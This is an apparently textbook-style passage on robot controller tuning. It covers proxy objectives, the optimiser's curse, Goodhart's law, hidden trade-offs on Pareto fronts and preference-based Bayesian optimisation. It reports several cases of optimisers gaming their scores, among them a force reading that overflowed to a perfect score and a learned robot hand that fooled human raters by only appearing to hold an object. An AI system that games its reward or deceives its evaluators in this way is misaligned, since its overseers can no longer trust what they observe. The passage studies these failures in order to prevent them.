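In the same project, Bora wanted the robot to lift one leg, and the training program made the task harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. It raised the difficulty at all seven checks, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (1.03 radians), but the average covered ten joints and the whole motion, so an error of that size for about 30% of the time added only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. Penalising falls did not help either, because a robot with both feet down rarely falls. To fix this, Bora checked the largest error and required the lifted foot to carry almost no weight.

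The KUKA arm's force score, which added up force over a whole run, could hide a short, hard contact in the same way.

### Saving energy by doing nothing

Stenger and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tunes a controller to save energy but sets no limit on how far the robot may stray from its target. The best solution under that objective is to set every gain to zero, because the controller then sends no commands and the motors use no energy.

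For example, suppose a motor should move a spring-loaded joint from position 0 to position 1. The motor's torque is the gain k times the remaining error, and the spring pulls back with a torque equal to the joint's position x. The joint comes to rest when k(1 − x) = x, which gives x = k / (k + 1). The motor's torque there is also k / (k + 1), and the heat it loses while holding the joint is proportional to the square of this torque.

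| Gain | Remaining error | Relative heat loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.81 |

A search that minimises only heat loss will choose a gain of 0. If the engineer restricts the gain to between 1 and 9, the search will choose 1. Limiting the error to 10% solves the problem, and the search then chooses 9, where the error is exactly 10%.

A robot team would soon notice this mistake, because the arm would not move. Subtler versions have occurred in Bayesian optimisation, including five-second trials that hid slow instability and pushes too gentle to move a block. However, these collections of cases cannot show how common the problem is. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions for being surprising. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 more from across machine learning and call such behaviour commonplace,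 but they chose their cases in a similar way.

### The optimiser's curse

Even when a score measures the right thing, the highest score can overstate how good a policy is. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and each gets one trial with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest score will on average be 1.54 above that policy's true average, because it comes from the luckiest of the ten runs. With 100 policies, the figure is about 2.51. If the standard deviation is 0.04 m/s, as for the unsteady gaits on Fox, the highest-scoring of 100 equally fast gaits would look about 0.10 m/s faster than it is.

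Smith and Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it does not depend on the policies being equally good. Let y be a policy's observed score and J its true average. Call the policy with the highest observed score "chosen" and the one with the highest true average "best". Then

y(chosen) − J(chosen) ≥ y(best) − J(best),

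because the chosen policy has at least as high a score and at most as high a true average. The right-hand side averages zero if the scores are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. The simulation optimisation bias that Muratore's team described has the same cause, with randomly drawn simulators in place of random noise.

The curse is weaker when the policies really differ. For three policies with evenly spaced true averages and noise of standard deviation 1, the results are:

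| Gap between neighbouring averages | Chance of choosing the best policy | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). A simulation error in their original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper reported. Errors that all policies share, such as a fresh battery that speeds up every gait, weaken the curse because they do not favour one policy over another.

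### What a surrogate model can correct

A surrogate model removes this bias if its assumptions are right. For policies whose scores are unrelated to each other, the Gaussian process prediction after one trial of each reduces to

μ = m + (y − m) × σ_f² / (σ_f² + σₙ²),

where m is the prior mean, σ_f² the prior variance and σₙ² the noise variance. The model moves each score back towards the prior mean, and moves it further when there is more noise. Given the data, the prediction is the correct average for every policy at once. It therefore remains correct for whichever policy the engineer picks, as long as the choice depends only on those data.

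Suppose the true averages of ten policies have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their observed scores has the same standard deviation. The highest observed score is then 2.18 above the prior mean on average, and half of that difference comes from noise.

| Estimate for the chosen policy | Promised | Delivered | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its observed score | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
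| Correct model | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Model that assumes noise of 0.5 instead of 1 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 |

All three methods choose the same policy here, and the wrong model only predicts too high a score for it. When some policies have had more trials than others, a wrong noise level can also change which policy is chosen. For ten equally good policies, a correct model would have a prior variance of 0 and predict the same score for all of them. A model that assumed a prior variance of 1 would still overestimate the chosen policy's score by 0.77.

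The guarantee also applies only to the average over many robots whose policies vary as the prior assumes. Ben-Haim asks where an engineer would get the prior's probabilities. One answer is to estimate the spread of true scores from the observed scores, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who wrote a similar paper a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers used it. Fitting a Gaussian process's variances to past trials applies the same idea, though a few dozen trials may give poor estimates.

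Stenger and colleagues advise choosing the tried setting with the best predicted mean instead of the best observed score. This requires no extra trials and, if the model is reasonable, removes most of the bias from selecting a setting that scored well by luck. It doesn't correct a score that rewards the wrong behaviour. If the score rewards a twisted waist, an accurate model will predict high scores for a twisted waist too.

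### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. People now use *Goodhart's law* for the broader idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

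*Regressional* Goodhart is the general form of the optimiser's curse. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. This error can remain even when trials are repeated. Suppose an engineer uses speed as a proxy for how useful a delivery robot is, and some fast gaits shake the cargo. Repeating each trial a hundred times gives a very accurate speed, but the fastest gait will still tend to be less useful than its speed suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. For the delivery robot, however, the correction requires data on how useful some of the gaits were, as well as their speeds.

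In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches extreme values at which the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Suppose a gait's usefulness equals its speed up to 0.5 m/s, but above that the cargo falls off and usefulness is 0.4 lower. A gait at 0.7 m/s is then worth 0.3, less than one at 0.4 m/s. An engineer who had watched only slow gaits would have had good reason to trust speed as a proxy. On Fox, speed remained a good proxy for staying upright throughout the range that Calandra's team tested.

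*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the search changes the measure without changing what the measure normally reflects. An engineer might judge the smoothness of a gait by how steady the robot's camera is. If the search can also adjust the neck, it may use the neck to steady the camera while the body jolts as much as before.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. It could describe a supplier who tunes a robot to pass a buyer's acceptance test. It does not describe the optimiser, because a Gaussian process and an acquisition formula have no goals.

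In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tails are long, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. Errors in a robot's measured speed could plausibly have long tails. The error may be small for most gaits, but a few gaits may make the tracking system lose the robot and record a speed of several metres per second.

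### A gait that drops off the front

With several objectives, a missing measurement can remove a good policy from the results altogether. Suppose a user cares about speed, energy saving and joint care, which means low wear on the joints. The robot measures only the first two. Three gaits have these values, and higher is better:

| Gait | Speed | Energy saving | Joint care (unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|---|
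| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On the measured scores, A dominates C because it is faster and saves the same amount of energy. B is faster than C and saves more energy. C is therefore not on the Pareto front and contributes nothing to the hypervolume. If the model already predicts C's speed and energy saving accurately, expected hypervolume improvement will not favour trying it.

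No gait dominates another when all three quantities are counted. A and B cover a volume of 0.111 from a reference point of (0, 0, 0), and C adds 0.193. If speed and energy saving matter equally to the user, C is the best choice when joint care matters more than half as much as either. But the user can't choose C, because the front contains only A and B, the two gaits that wear out the joints.

The main attraction of a Pareto front is that the user can leave the weights open until the end of the search, and then choose between speed and energy saving. This does not fix the fault here, which comes from leaving a quantity out of the objectives rather than from how the objectives are weighted.

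### When the search trades away what it does not measure

In the example, the unmeasured quantity was low on the front by construction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this must happen. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit, having more of one means having less of another.
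- The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The optimiser keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

Their first theorem is that if the search converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the search would not yet have reached its best point.

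This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. If that holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The theorem also shows that without that condition, some incomplete proxies do not lead to unlimited loss.

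Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. No attribute can fall below 0, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The proxy keeps rising as the optimiser moves resources to the two measured attributes. The total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the measured attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach 0.

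At the start, revenue and engagement were the attributes most worth improving because they were scarce. The proxy became wrong only halfway through. This often happens in tuning, where a score works well in early trials and then starts to reward odd behaviour. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is sound.

The assumptions fit robot tuning only partly. Improving one quantity on a robot does not always worsen another. The tuned quadrotor moved both faster and more smoothly because its original controller was poor. Trade-offs become more likely once the search has made such easy improvements. A search over four controller gains also cannot set joint wear independently of speed, so it may never reach the worst possible wear. It usually stops after a few dozen trials, well before the optimum. The loss is limited to the price of the robot unless someone is close enough to be hurt.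 The theorem on unlimited loss therefore does not apply, but it is reasonable to expect unmeasured qualities to get worse near the end of a successful search.

Bora reaches a similar conclusion without assuming limited resources. If no term in the objective includes a joint angle, the angle's value depends on its side effects on the rest of the score. Even small side effects send the joint to its limit if the score always improves by turning the same way. A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q is the angle and q₀ the preferred one, prevents this. If the side effect adds 0.1 per radian to the score and μ is 0.5, the joint settles 0.1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.1 radians from the preferred angle, or about 6°, instead of 45°.

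Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, so that any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. For a robot, this would mean holding joint wear constant without measuring it, which is hardly possible. Searching only near a gait that already works comes closest, but a small change in a controller gain can still cause a large change in wear.

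In the second remedy, a person regularly reviews all the attributes and changes the proxy to cover those that currently matter most. In the content example, this would mean adding diversity and well-being once all four reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round improves the outcome, provided the rounds are short and the optimiser sacrifices omitted attributes only when this raises the measured ones. Without the second condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

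### Uncertainty about the score and doubt about the purpose

The value of a policy to its user can be written as

purpose(θ) = J(θ) + gap(θ),

where J(θ) is the average measured score and the gap is everything the score misses. The surrogate model's standard deviation σ(θ) describes uncertainty about J(θ) only. Repeating a setting reduces σ(θ) but has no effect on the gap.

Two robots could have identical speeds and energy use at every setting, even though gait A ruins a knee within a week on only one of them. A search that measures only speed and energy use would get the same data from both robots, so it would fit the same model, choose the same trials and recommend the same gait. No acquisition function can distinguish the robots, because the data do not include knee damage. Uncertainty-aware and risk-averse methods have the same limit, because they account only for uncertainty and variation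 in the measured scores.

A larger β does not help either, because it widens the safety margin only on quantities that have a limit. For the quadrotor that crashed with a limit on position error alone, a higher β might have delayed the crash by slowing the search, but rotation, the actual danger, would still have had no limit.

More data can increase confidence in a wrong result. Bora tested how well the humanoid recovered from pushes by starting many simulated robots together and pushing them all at the same moment, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. Adding robots would have made these figures more precise but no more accurate. When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment, harder pushes caused more falls, as expected. A Gaussian process fitted to the original results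 would have given a misleading estimate with a small standard deviation.

An engineer could in principle also model the gap between meeting an objective and serving its purpose, but this requires some trials in which somebody measures or judges how well the robot serves that purpose.

### Would more objectives help?

The obvious fix is to measure joint care and add it as a third objective. This fully solves the problem in the example, because C returns to the front. When someone knows what is missing and can measure it, there is little reason not to add it.

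Adding objectives works less well as a general remedy. Each new objective is another proxy and can put useless policies on the Pareto front, as the force score did with the failed pushes. Krcah's second attempt at scoring jumps shows that a better measure may have a different loophole. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures leads to much the same dynamics as using one.

A long list of objectives also makes the front less selective. If 100 gaits have scores that are unrelated across objectives, the average number on the front is:

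| Objectives | Gaits on the front, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |

With five objectives, dominance rules out only about half of the gaits, and the user has to choose among the rest. Real objectives are often related, which changes these numbers, but the front generally grows as objectives are added. Each objective also needs its own surrogate model, fitted to the same few dozen trials.

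### Limits, small policies and short searches

Hard constraints are often better than extra objectives because a user cannot trade them away. A limit on tracking error rules out the zero-gain controller, and a limit on joint wear would rule out A and B but leave C. The search tends to use all the slack a limit allows, as it did with the spring-loaded joint, so the engineer has to set the limit at a value that would be acceptable if reached.

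A constraint still applies only to a measured quantity. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search that was supposed to make a simulated system stop aircraft gently on a carrier. The search found forces so large that the recorded number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score. The same solution would have satisfied a limit on that number. In another case, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could only push a box. MAP-Elites found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm picked the box up despite the restriction.

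A policy with few parameters offers more protection because it limits what the robot can do. Tuning four threshold angles on Fox could not have produced an elbow walk. An engineer can also inspect a handful of gains and notice that they are all zero. But the zero-gain failure needs only one parameter, and the twisted waist involved one joint. Having few parameters reduces the number of strange solutions but does not ensure that the highest-scoring solution is sensible. The protection also weakens when the few parameters select from behaviours that a larger search produced, as in the project by Cully's team.

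Short searches help because they test fewer candidates. The optimiser's curse grows from 1.54 for ten candidates to 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. A short search is also less likely to find a rare loophole. If one setting in 1,000 exploits a faulty sensor, 30 random trials have a 3% chance of including such a setting, compared with 95% for 3,000 trials. Bora's humanoid went through about 660 million simulated control steps, roughly five months of robot time, so its training had far more opportunity to find loopholes than a search on hardware.

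Bayesian optimisation, however, uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. If the score rises steadily towards a bad solution, as energy saving does when the gains approach zero, a few trials will be enough to lead the search there. A short search therefore protects well against an isolated loophole but poorly against a proxy that rewards the wrong behaviour over a wide region. Such a proxy is easier for an engineer to spot in advance than an isolated loophole.

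### A person choosing from the front

Finally, a person can look at the front and reject solutions that make no sense, which is an advantage over a single weighted score. The operators of the KUKA arm could reject the failed pushes this way. Bora's twisted waist would also be obvious to anyone who watched the robot, even though it looked better in the logged figures.

Watching a replay reveals only visible faults, and nobody can see a knee wearing out in ten seconds. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Reinforcement learning produced a hand that moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Choosing once from six or eight finished policies involves much less optimisation,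 and the search cannot adapt to what fools the viewer. It can adapt if people are asked for their preferences throughout the search, but asking them can also bring in qualities that nobody knew how to measure.

The other difficulty is that the person chooses from the front, and C is not on it. An engineer can recover C by looking through all the trials instead of only the undominated ones, if the optimiser tried it. The engineer can also keep one measurement, such as the temperature of the knee motor, out of the search and check it on the final candidates. The search has not selected for a good temperature, so the temperature is a fairer test of the candidates than their scores are. If the engineer keeps restarting the search until the temperature looks good, the temperature becomes another proxy.

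## Letting people judge the behaviour instead of a formula

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* uses a person's judgement throughout the search instead of once at the end. The robot runs two settings, the person says which behaviour they prefer, and the optimiser uses the answer to choose the next pair. Nobody has to write down an objective, so a quality such as comfort can guide the search even if no sensor measures it.

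The method asks people to compare behaviours because their ratings are unreliable. Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that people's rating scales shift over time and context influences their ratings, but they are more consistent when they say which of two behaviours feels better.

### From choices to a hidden utility

The model assumes that every setting θ has a utility f(θ) for the person, which takes the place of the average score J(θ). Each time the person experiences a setting, they form an impression equal to f(θ) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They then choose the setting that made the better impression, so

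P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) ).

Statisticians call this a *probit* likelihood. The √2 is there because both impressions are noisy. If utility is scaled so that √2 σ equals 1, a person picks a setting that is better by 1 with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84, and picks the worse one about one time in six. When the difference is 3, they pick the worse one only 0.1% of the time. Some teams use a logistic curve instead. If it is scaled to give the same 0.84 at a difference of 1, the chance of picking the worse setting when the difference is 3 is 0.7%, so a single careless answer distorts the model less.

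A Gaussian process then represents f, as it did the measured scores. Suppose A and B are too far apart to give information about each other, and each has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the person prefers A, its predicted utility rises to 0.46 and B's falls to −0.46, while both standard deviations fall to 0.89. In the first worked example, a single numerical score reduced the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45. Repeating the comparison forever would reduce each standard deviation only to 0.71, because the answers depend only on the gap between A and B, not on how good the two are compared with everything else.

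The next pair should be likely to contain a setting that the person will like. A common acquisition function is the *expected utility of the best option*,

EUBO(A, B) = E[ max( f(A), f(B) ) ].

Suppose the favourite gait so far has a predicted utility of 0.5. A similar gait has a predicted utility of 0.4, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. An unfamiliar gait has a predicted utility of 0, but its difference from the favourite has a standard deviation of 1.2. Pairing the favourite with the similar gait gives an EUBO of 0.58, and pairing it with the unfamiliar one gives 0.77, so the optimiser selects the unfamiliar gait for comparison with the favourite.

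### Exoskeletons and a prosthetic knee

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tuned the step length of Atalante, a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs. Three able-bodied volunteers completed 20 trials each, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Wearers found it hard to remember more than two trials, so the team asked them to compare each trial only with the one before. Wearers could also ask for a longer or shorter step.

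Each volunteer then walked with the step lengths that the model rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three volunteers' rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance one time in 216. But the test was fairly easy, because it used gaits that the model rated far apart. The team also measured the wearers' energy use, an obvious proxy for comfort, but this did not help predict their preferences because Atalante's motors do the walking.

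Tucker, Cheng and colleagues tuned six gait parameters in a second study, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020). Ten values for each parameter would make a million combinations, too many for the model to update between trials. Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, therefore considers only the settings along a random line through the current favourite, plus those already tried. Thatte and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in 2018 by using expert knowledge to narrow the search space beforehand.

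Six able-bodied people did 30 trials each, which took about an hour. Without telling them, the team then compared each person's predicted favourite with four random gaits. Four people preferred the predicted favourite every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. The predicted favourite won 20 of the 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that the method learns something. But beating random gaits is an easy test, and the method seems to have failed for one of the six people.

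The wearers also preferred different gaits. One formula rewarded gaits in which the body's centre of mass stays close to the point where the foot presses on the ground. It matched all of one participant's choices but only half of another's. A formula that favoured more dynamic walking matched all of the second participant's choices but only 12.5% of the first's, so no single formula would have suited both.

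People can answer only a limited number of questions. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used 12 comparisons per person, a number chosen after a pilot study to avoid tiring people or letting them forget the options. Taddei and colleagues, who tune four parameters of a motorised prosthetic knee, stop once the predicted favourite has stayed within 10% of the same point for several rounds, since users rarely notice smaller differences. In simulation, their method found better settings than random pairs or a line-based search on all four test functions, but the simulated users never gave an inconsistent answer. Taddei and colleagues also report measurable improvements in users' movement in real trials.

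### Walking robots

A person can judge a robot by watching it rather than wearing it. In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) tuned two walking robots this way. The operator watched each setting for about a minute, then compared it with the previous one and labelled it "very bad", "neutral" or "very good".

AMBER, a robot that moves in a single plane, had six parameters to tune. None of the first settings let it walk unaided, but after 50 rounds, which took an hour, the search had found three "very good" settings. Cassie, which moves in all directions, had 12 parameters with eight values each, or about 69 billion combinations. The team ran that search for 100 rounds with an expert and another 100 with a novice. Each search ended with a gait that the operator liked best, and the robot also followed its planned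 movements more accurately. The novice still relied on an expert to set the range of each parameter in advance.

The operators listened for harsh noise and looked for violent impacts, drift and unnatural walking. This could partly solve the earlier problem of unmeasured joint wear, since a person might reject a gait that makes the knee grind even if nobody has thought to measure wear. *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (2020) describes a related experiment on AMBER, in which the operator followed a ranked list of criteria that began with "capable of walking". Such a list makes judgements more consistent, but it also partly limits them to what someone thought to write down, as a written objective does.

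Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used a person's preferences to decide how cautious a four-legged robot should be around obstacles. A safety filter changed the robot's steering commands when it came too close to an obstacle. With filter settings based on worst-case estimates, the robot was safe but stopped progressing towards its goal, so the person compared less cautious settings and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe". The team ran 30 rounds in simulation, plus seven indoors and three outdoors, with three settings per round.

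Their algorithm tries a setting if its predicted utility minus half a standard deviation is above the threshold for "safe". A setting right at this limit has a 31% chance of being unsafe under the model, compared with 2.3% for SafeOpt with β = 2. The robot learned to pass between the obstacles with only minor violations in simulation. Cosner and colleagues state that the method avoids unsafe settings but does not guarantee that it will never try one. They consider this acceptable because the filter still provides some protection.

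The preferred setting became less cautious as the search went on. The parameter that controls the margin against disturbances fell from 0.6 indoors to 0.1 outdoors. A person who watches a few successful runs on grass cannot tell whether 0.1 leaves enough margin for a rare stumble.

### An expert who disagreed with a formula

In *How to Capture Human Preference*, De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) tested whether an expert could write the objective as a formula. An industrial arm pushed a block to a target, and the expert's formula penalised slow pushes, inaccurate final positions and abrupt sideways movements. After seeing real pushes, the team changed the weights to fit the expert's choices better, which raised the weight on accuracy relative to time about twentyfold. Even with the new weights, the expert sometimes preferred the push that scored worse.

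Some of this disagreement may be noise. Under the probit model, even someone with a fixed utility sometimes picks the worse option, so no formula can match every choice. But the team also found that the written formula did not penalise a large correction at the end of a push. A model fitted to the expert's comparisons gave a low rating to one slow push with this fault.

The team then froze this model and used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to search for the setting with the highest score on it. The resulting pushes looked good to the expert. They also scored better on the frozen model than those from the original search, but that is weak evidence because the second search was optimising that score. Freezing the model also removes a safeguard, since the person can no longer object when the search finds a setting whose score is too high.

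### Asking throughout or choosing from a finished front

*Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Coutinho, Castillo and Reis, 2024) compared preference questions with a multi-objective search. Two parameters of a simulated industrial controller were tuned, and one expert judged its responses. The multi-objective search used expected hypervolume improvement to reduce both tracking error and the amount of control movement. At the end, the expert saw three points from its Pareto front, then chose between the best results of the preference search, the multi-objective search and a search with random pairs.

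| Experiments per search | Comparisons during the preference search | Times the expert chose its result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 3 of 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 of 5 |

The result with 30 experiments could easily be luck, because random choices among three options would favour the preference search at least three times in five about 21% of the time. The result with 15 experiments is much stronger, because five out of five would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. It is also plausible that the preference search did better because it concentrated on responses the expert liked, while the multi-objective search used experiments on parts of the front the expert would never choose. But the study had only one judge and no robot, and showing more than three points might have helped the multi-objective search.

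The preference search needed fewer experiments because it relied on more questions to the user, and its result fitted only that person's preferences. A second user with different tastes could choose another point from the finished front without new trials, but would have to answer a new set of questions to use the preference search.

### Reporting a crash as well as a preference

A comparison records which behaviour the person preferred but not by how much. If a drone crashes in one trial and flies slightly clumsily in the other, the model learns only that the second trial was better, which is all it would learn if both flights had gone well. If both trials crash, the person still has to choose one, and the model then raises its estimate of how good that setting is, even though it led to a crash.

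*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduces CrashPBO, a method that lets the person judging the robot's behaviour report crashes too. It adds a virtual comparison between each crashed setting and every successful one, and the crashed setting always loses. It never compares two crashes, so 12 successes and three crashes give 36 virtual comparisons. CrashPBO doesn't need anyone to invent a bad score for crashes, as some methods for crash constraints do.

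Suppose the settings are far apart, each utility has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the answers contain no noise. A setting that loses one comparison has a predicted utility of −0.56. If it loses to five successful settings, the prediction falls to −1.27. The model also lowers its predictions for nearby settings, so the optimiser is less likely to try them.

Menn and colleagues tested CrashPBO on standard functions and on random functions with one to eight parameters, counting roughly the worst half of each space as crashes. The share of trials that crashed depended on which settings the simulated person compared:

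| Comparison | Without crash reports | With crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| New setting with the best so far | 30% | 11% |
| New setting with the previous one | 34% | 17% |
| Two new settings | 18% | 12% |

The team reports up to 63% fewer crashes, which is the reduction in the first row. For someone who would otherwise have compared two new settings, crashes fall only from 18% to 11% at best. Final performance hardly changed. On the standard functions, where the model's assumptions were not exactly right, CrashPBO crashed slightly less often than SafeOpt with β = 2 and found better settings. However, the test suited CrashPBO because every crash had a low utility by definition. On a robot, the most exciting behaviour may be right next to a crash, and the virtual comparisons would then steer the search away from it.

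The team also tried the method on three robots:

- **Quadcopter backflips.** Three lab members each tuned two timing parameters over 15 trials. One ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes. A trial with a crash typically took 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one.
- **Furuta pendulum.** Over 20 trials, four attempts to swing the pole up failed with CrashPBO, eight failed with ordinary preference questions and nine with random settings. With a 5-gram weight added, the numbers were six, eight and 12.
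- **Mini Wheelbot, a self-balancing unicycle robot.** A driver tuned four parameters for two courses and reported four crashes on one and three on the other. The three were rejections of settings that turned too slowly, since CrashPBO lets people report any behaviour they strongly dislike as a crash.

The backflips are the best argument for preferences, because no single formula would have produced all three. The pendulum results favour CrashPBO over ordinary preference questions, but with one search per method the difference could be luck. One starting setting failed under CrashPBO but succeeded under the ordinary method, which shows that a single unlucky run can rank a decent setting below every successful one. Menn and colleagues do not claim that the method is safe. They assume that the robot can recover from every crash, so the method would suit a small quadcopter better than a heavy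 humanoid.

### What a person cannot judge

People can compare only what they notice. If a gait makes the robot fall in one run out of 50, someone who watches it twice has only a 4% chance of seeing a fall. Slow damage, such as a silent crack in a gear, is even harder to notice.

A preference is therefore also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Optimising for it can produce behaviour that only looks right, as with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object. Choosing once from a finished Pareto front avoids this risk, and the risk is small when people answer only a few dozen questions.

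Tucker and colleagues note that a wearer's preferences may change over time, but their model assumes a fixed utility. It therefore treats the change as noise, and the early answers keep biasing the search towards gaits that the wearer no longer likes.

When several people judge the robot, their combined preferences can be impossible to represent with a single utility function. Suppose one person ranks three gaits A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so an optimiser that learns from majority votes has no best gait to find. Someone has to decide whose preferences count, for example by giving each user a separate setting.

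Preferences work best for qualities that a person can feel or see within a trial, such as comfort and style. Forces, temperatures and wear need sensors and limits, even when a person is judging the behaviour. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines preferences and numerical data in one model. To reduce the number of questions the person must answer, it uses simulated or measured quantities that should correlate with their judgement. These quantities bring a proxy back into the search, but the person's answers can still correct it.
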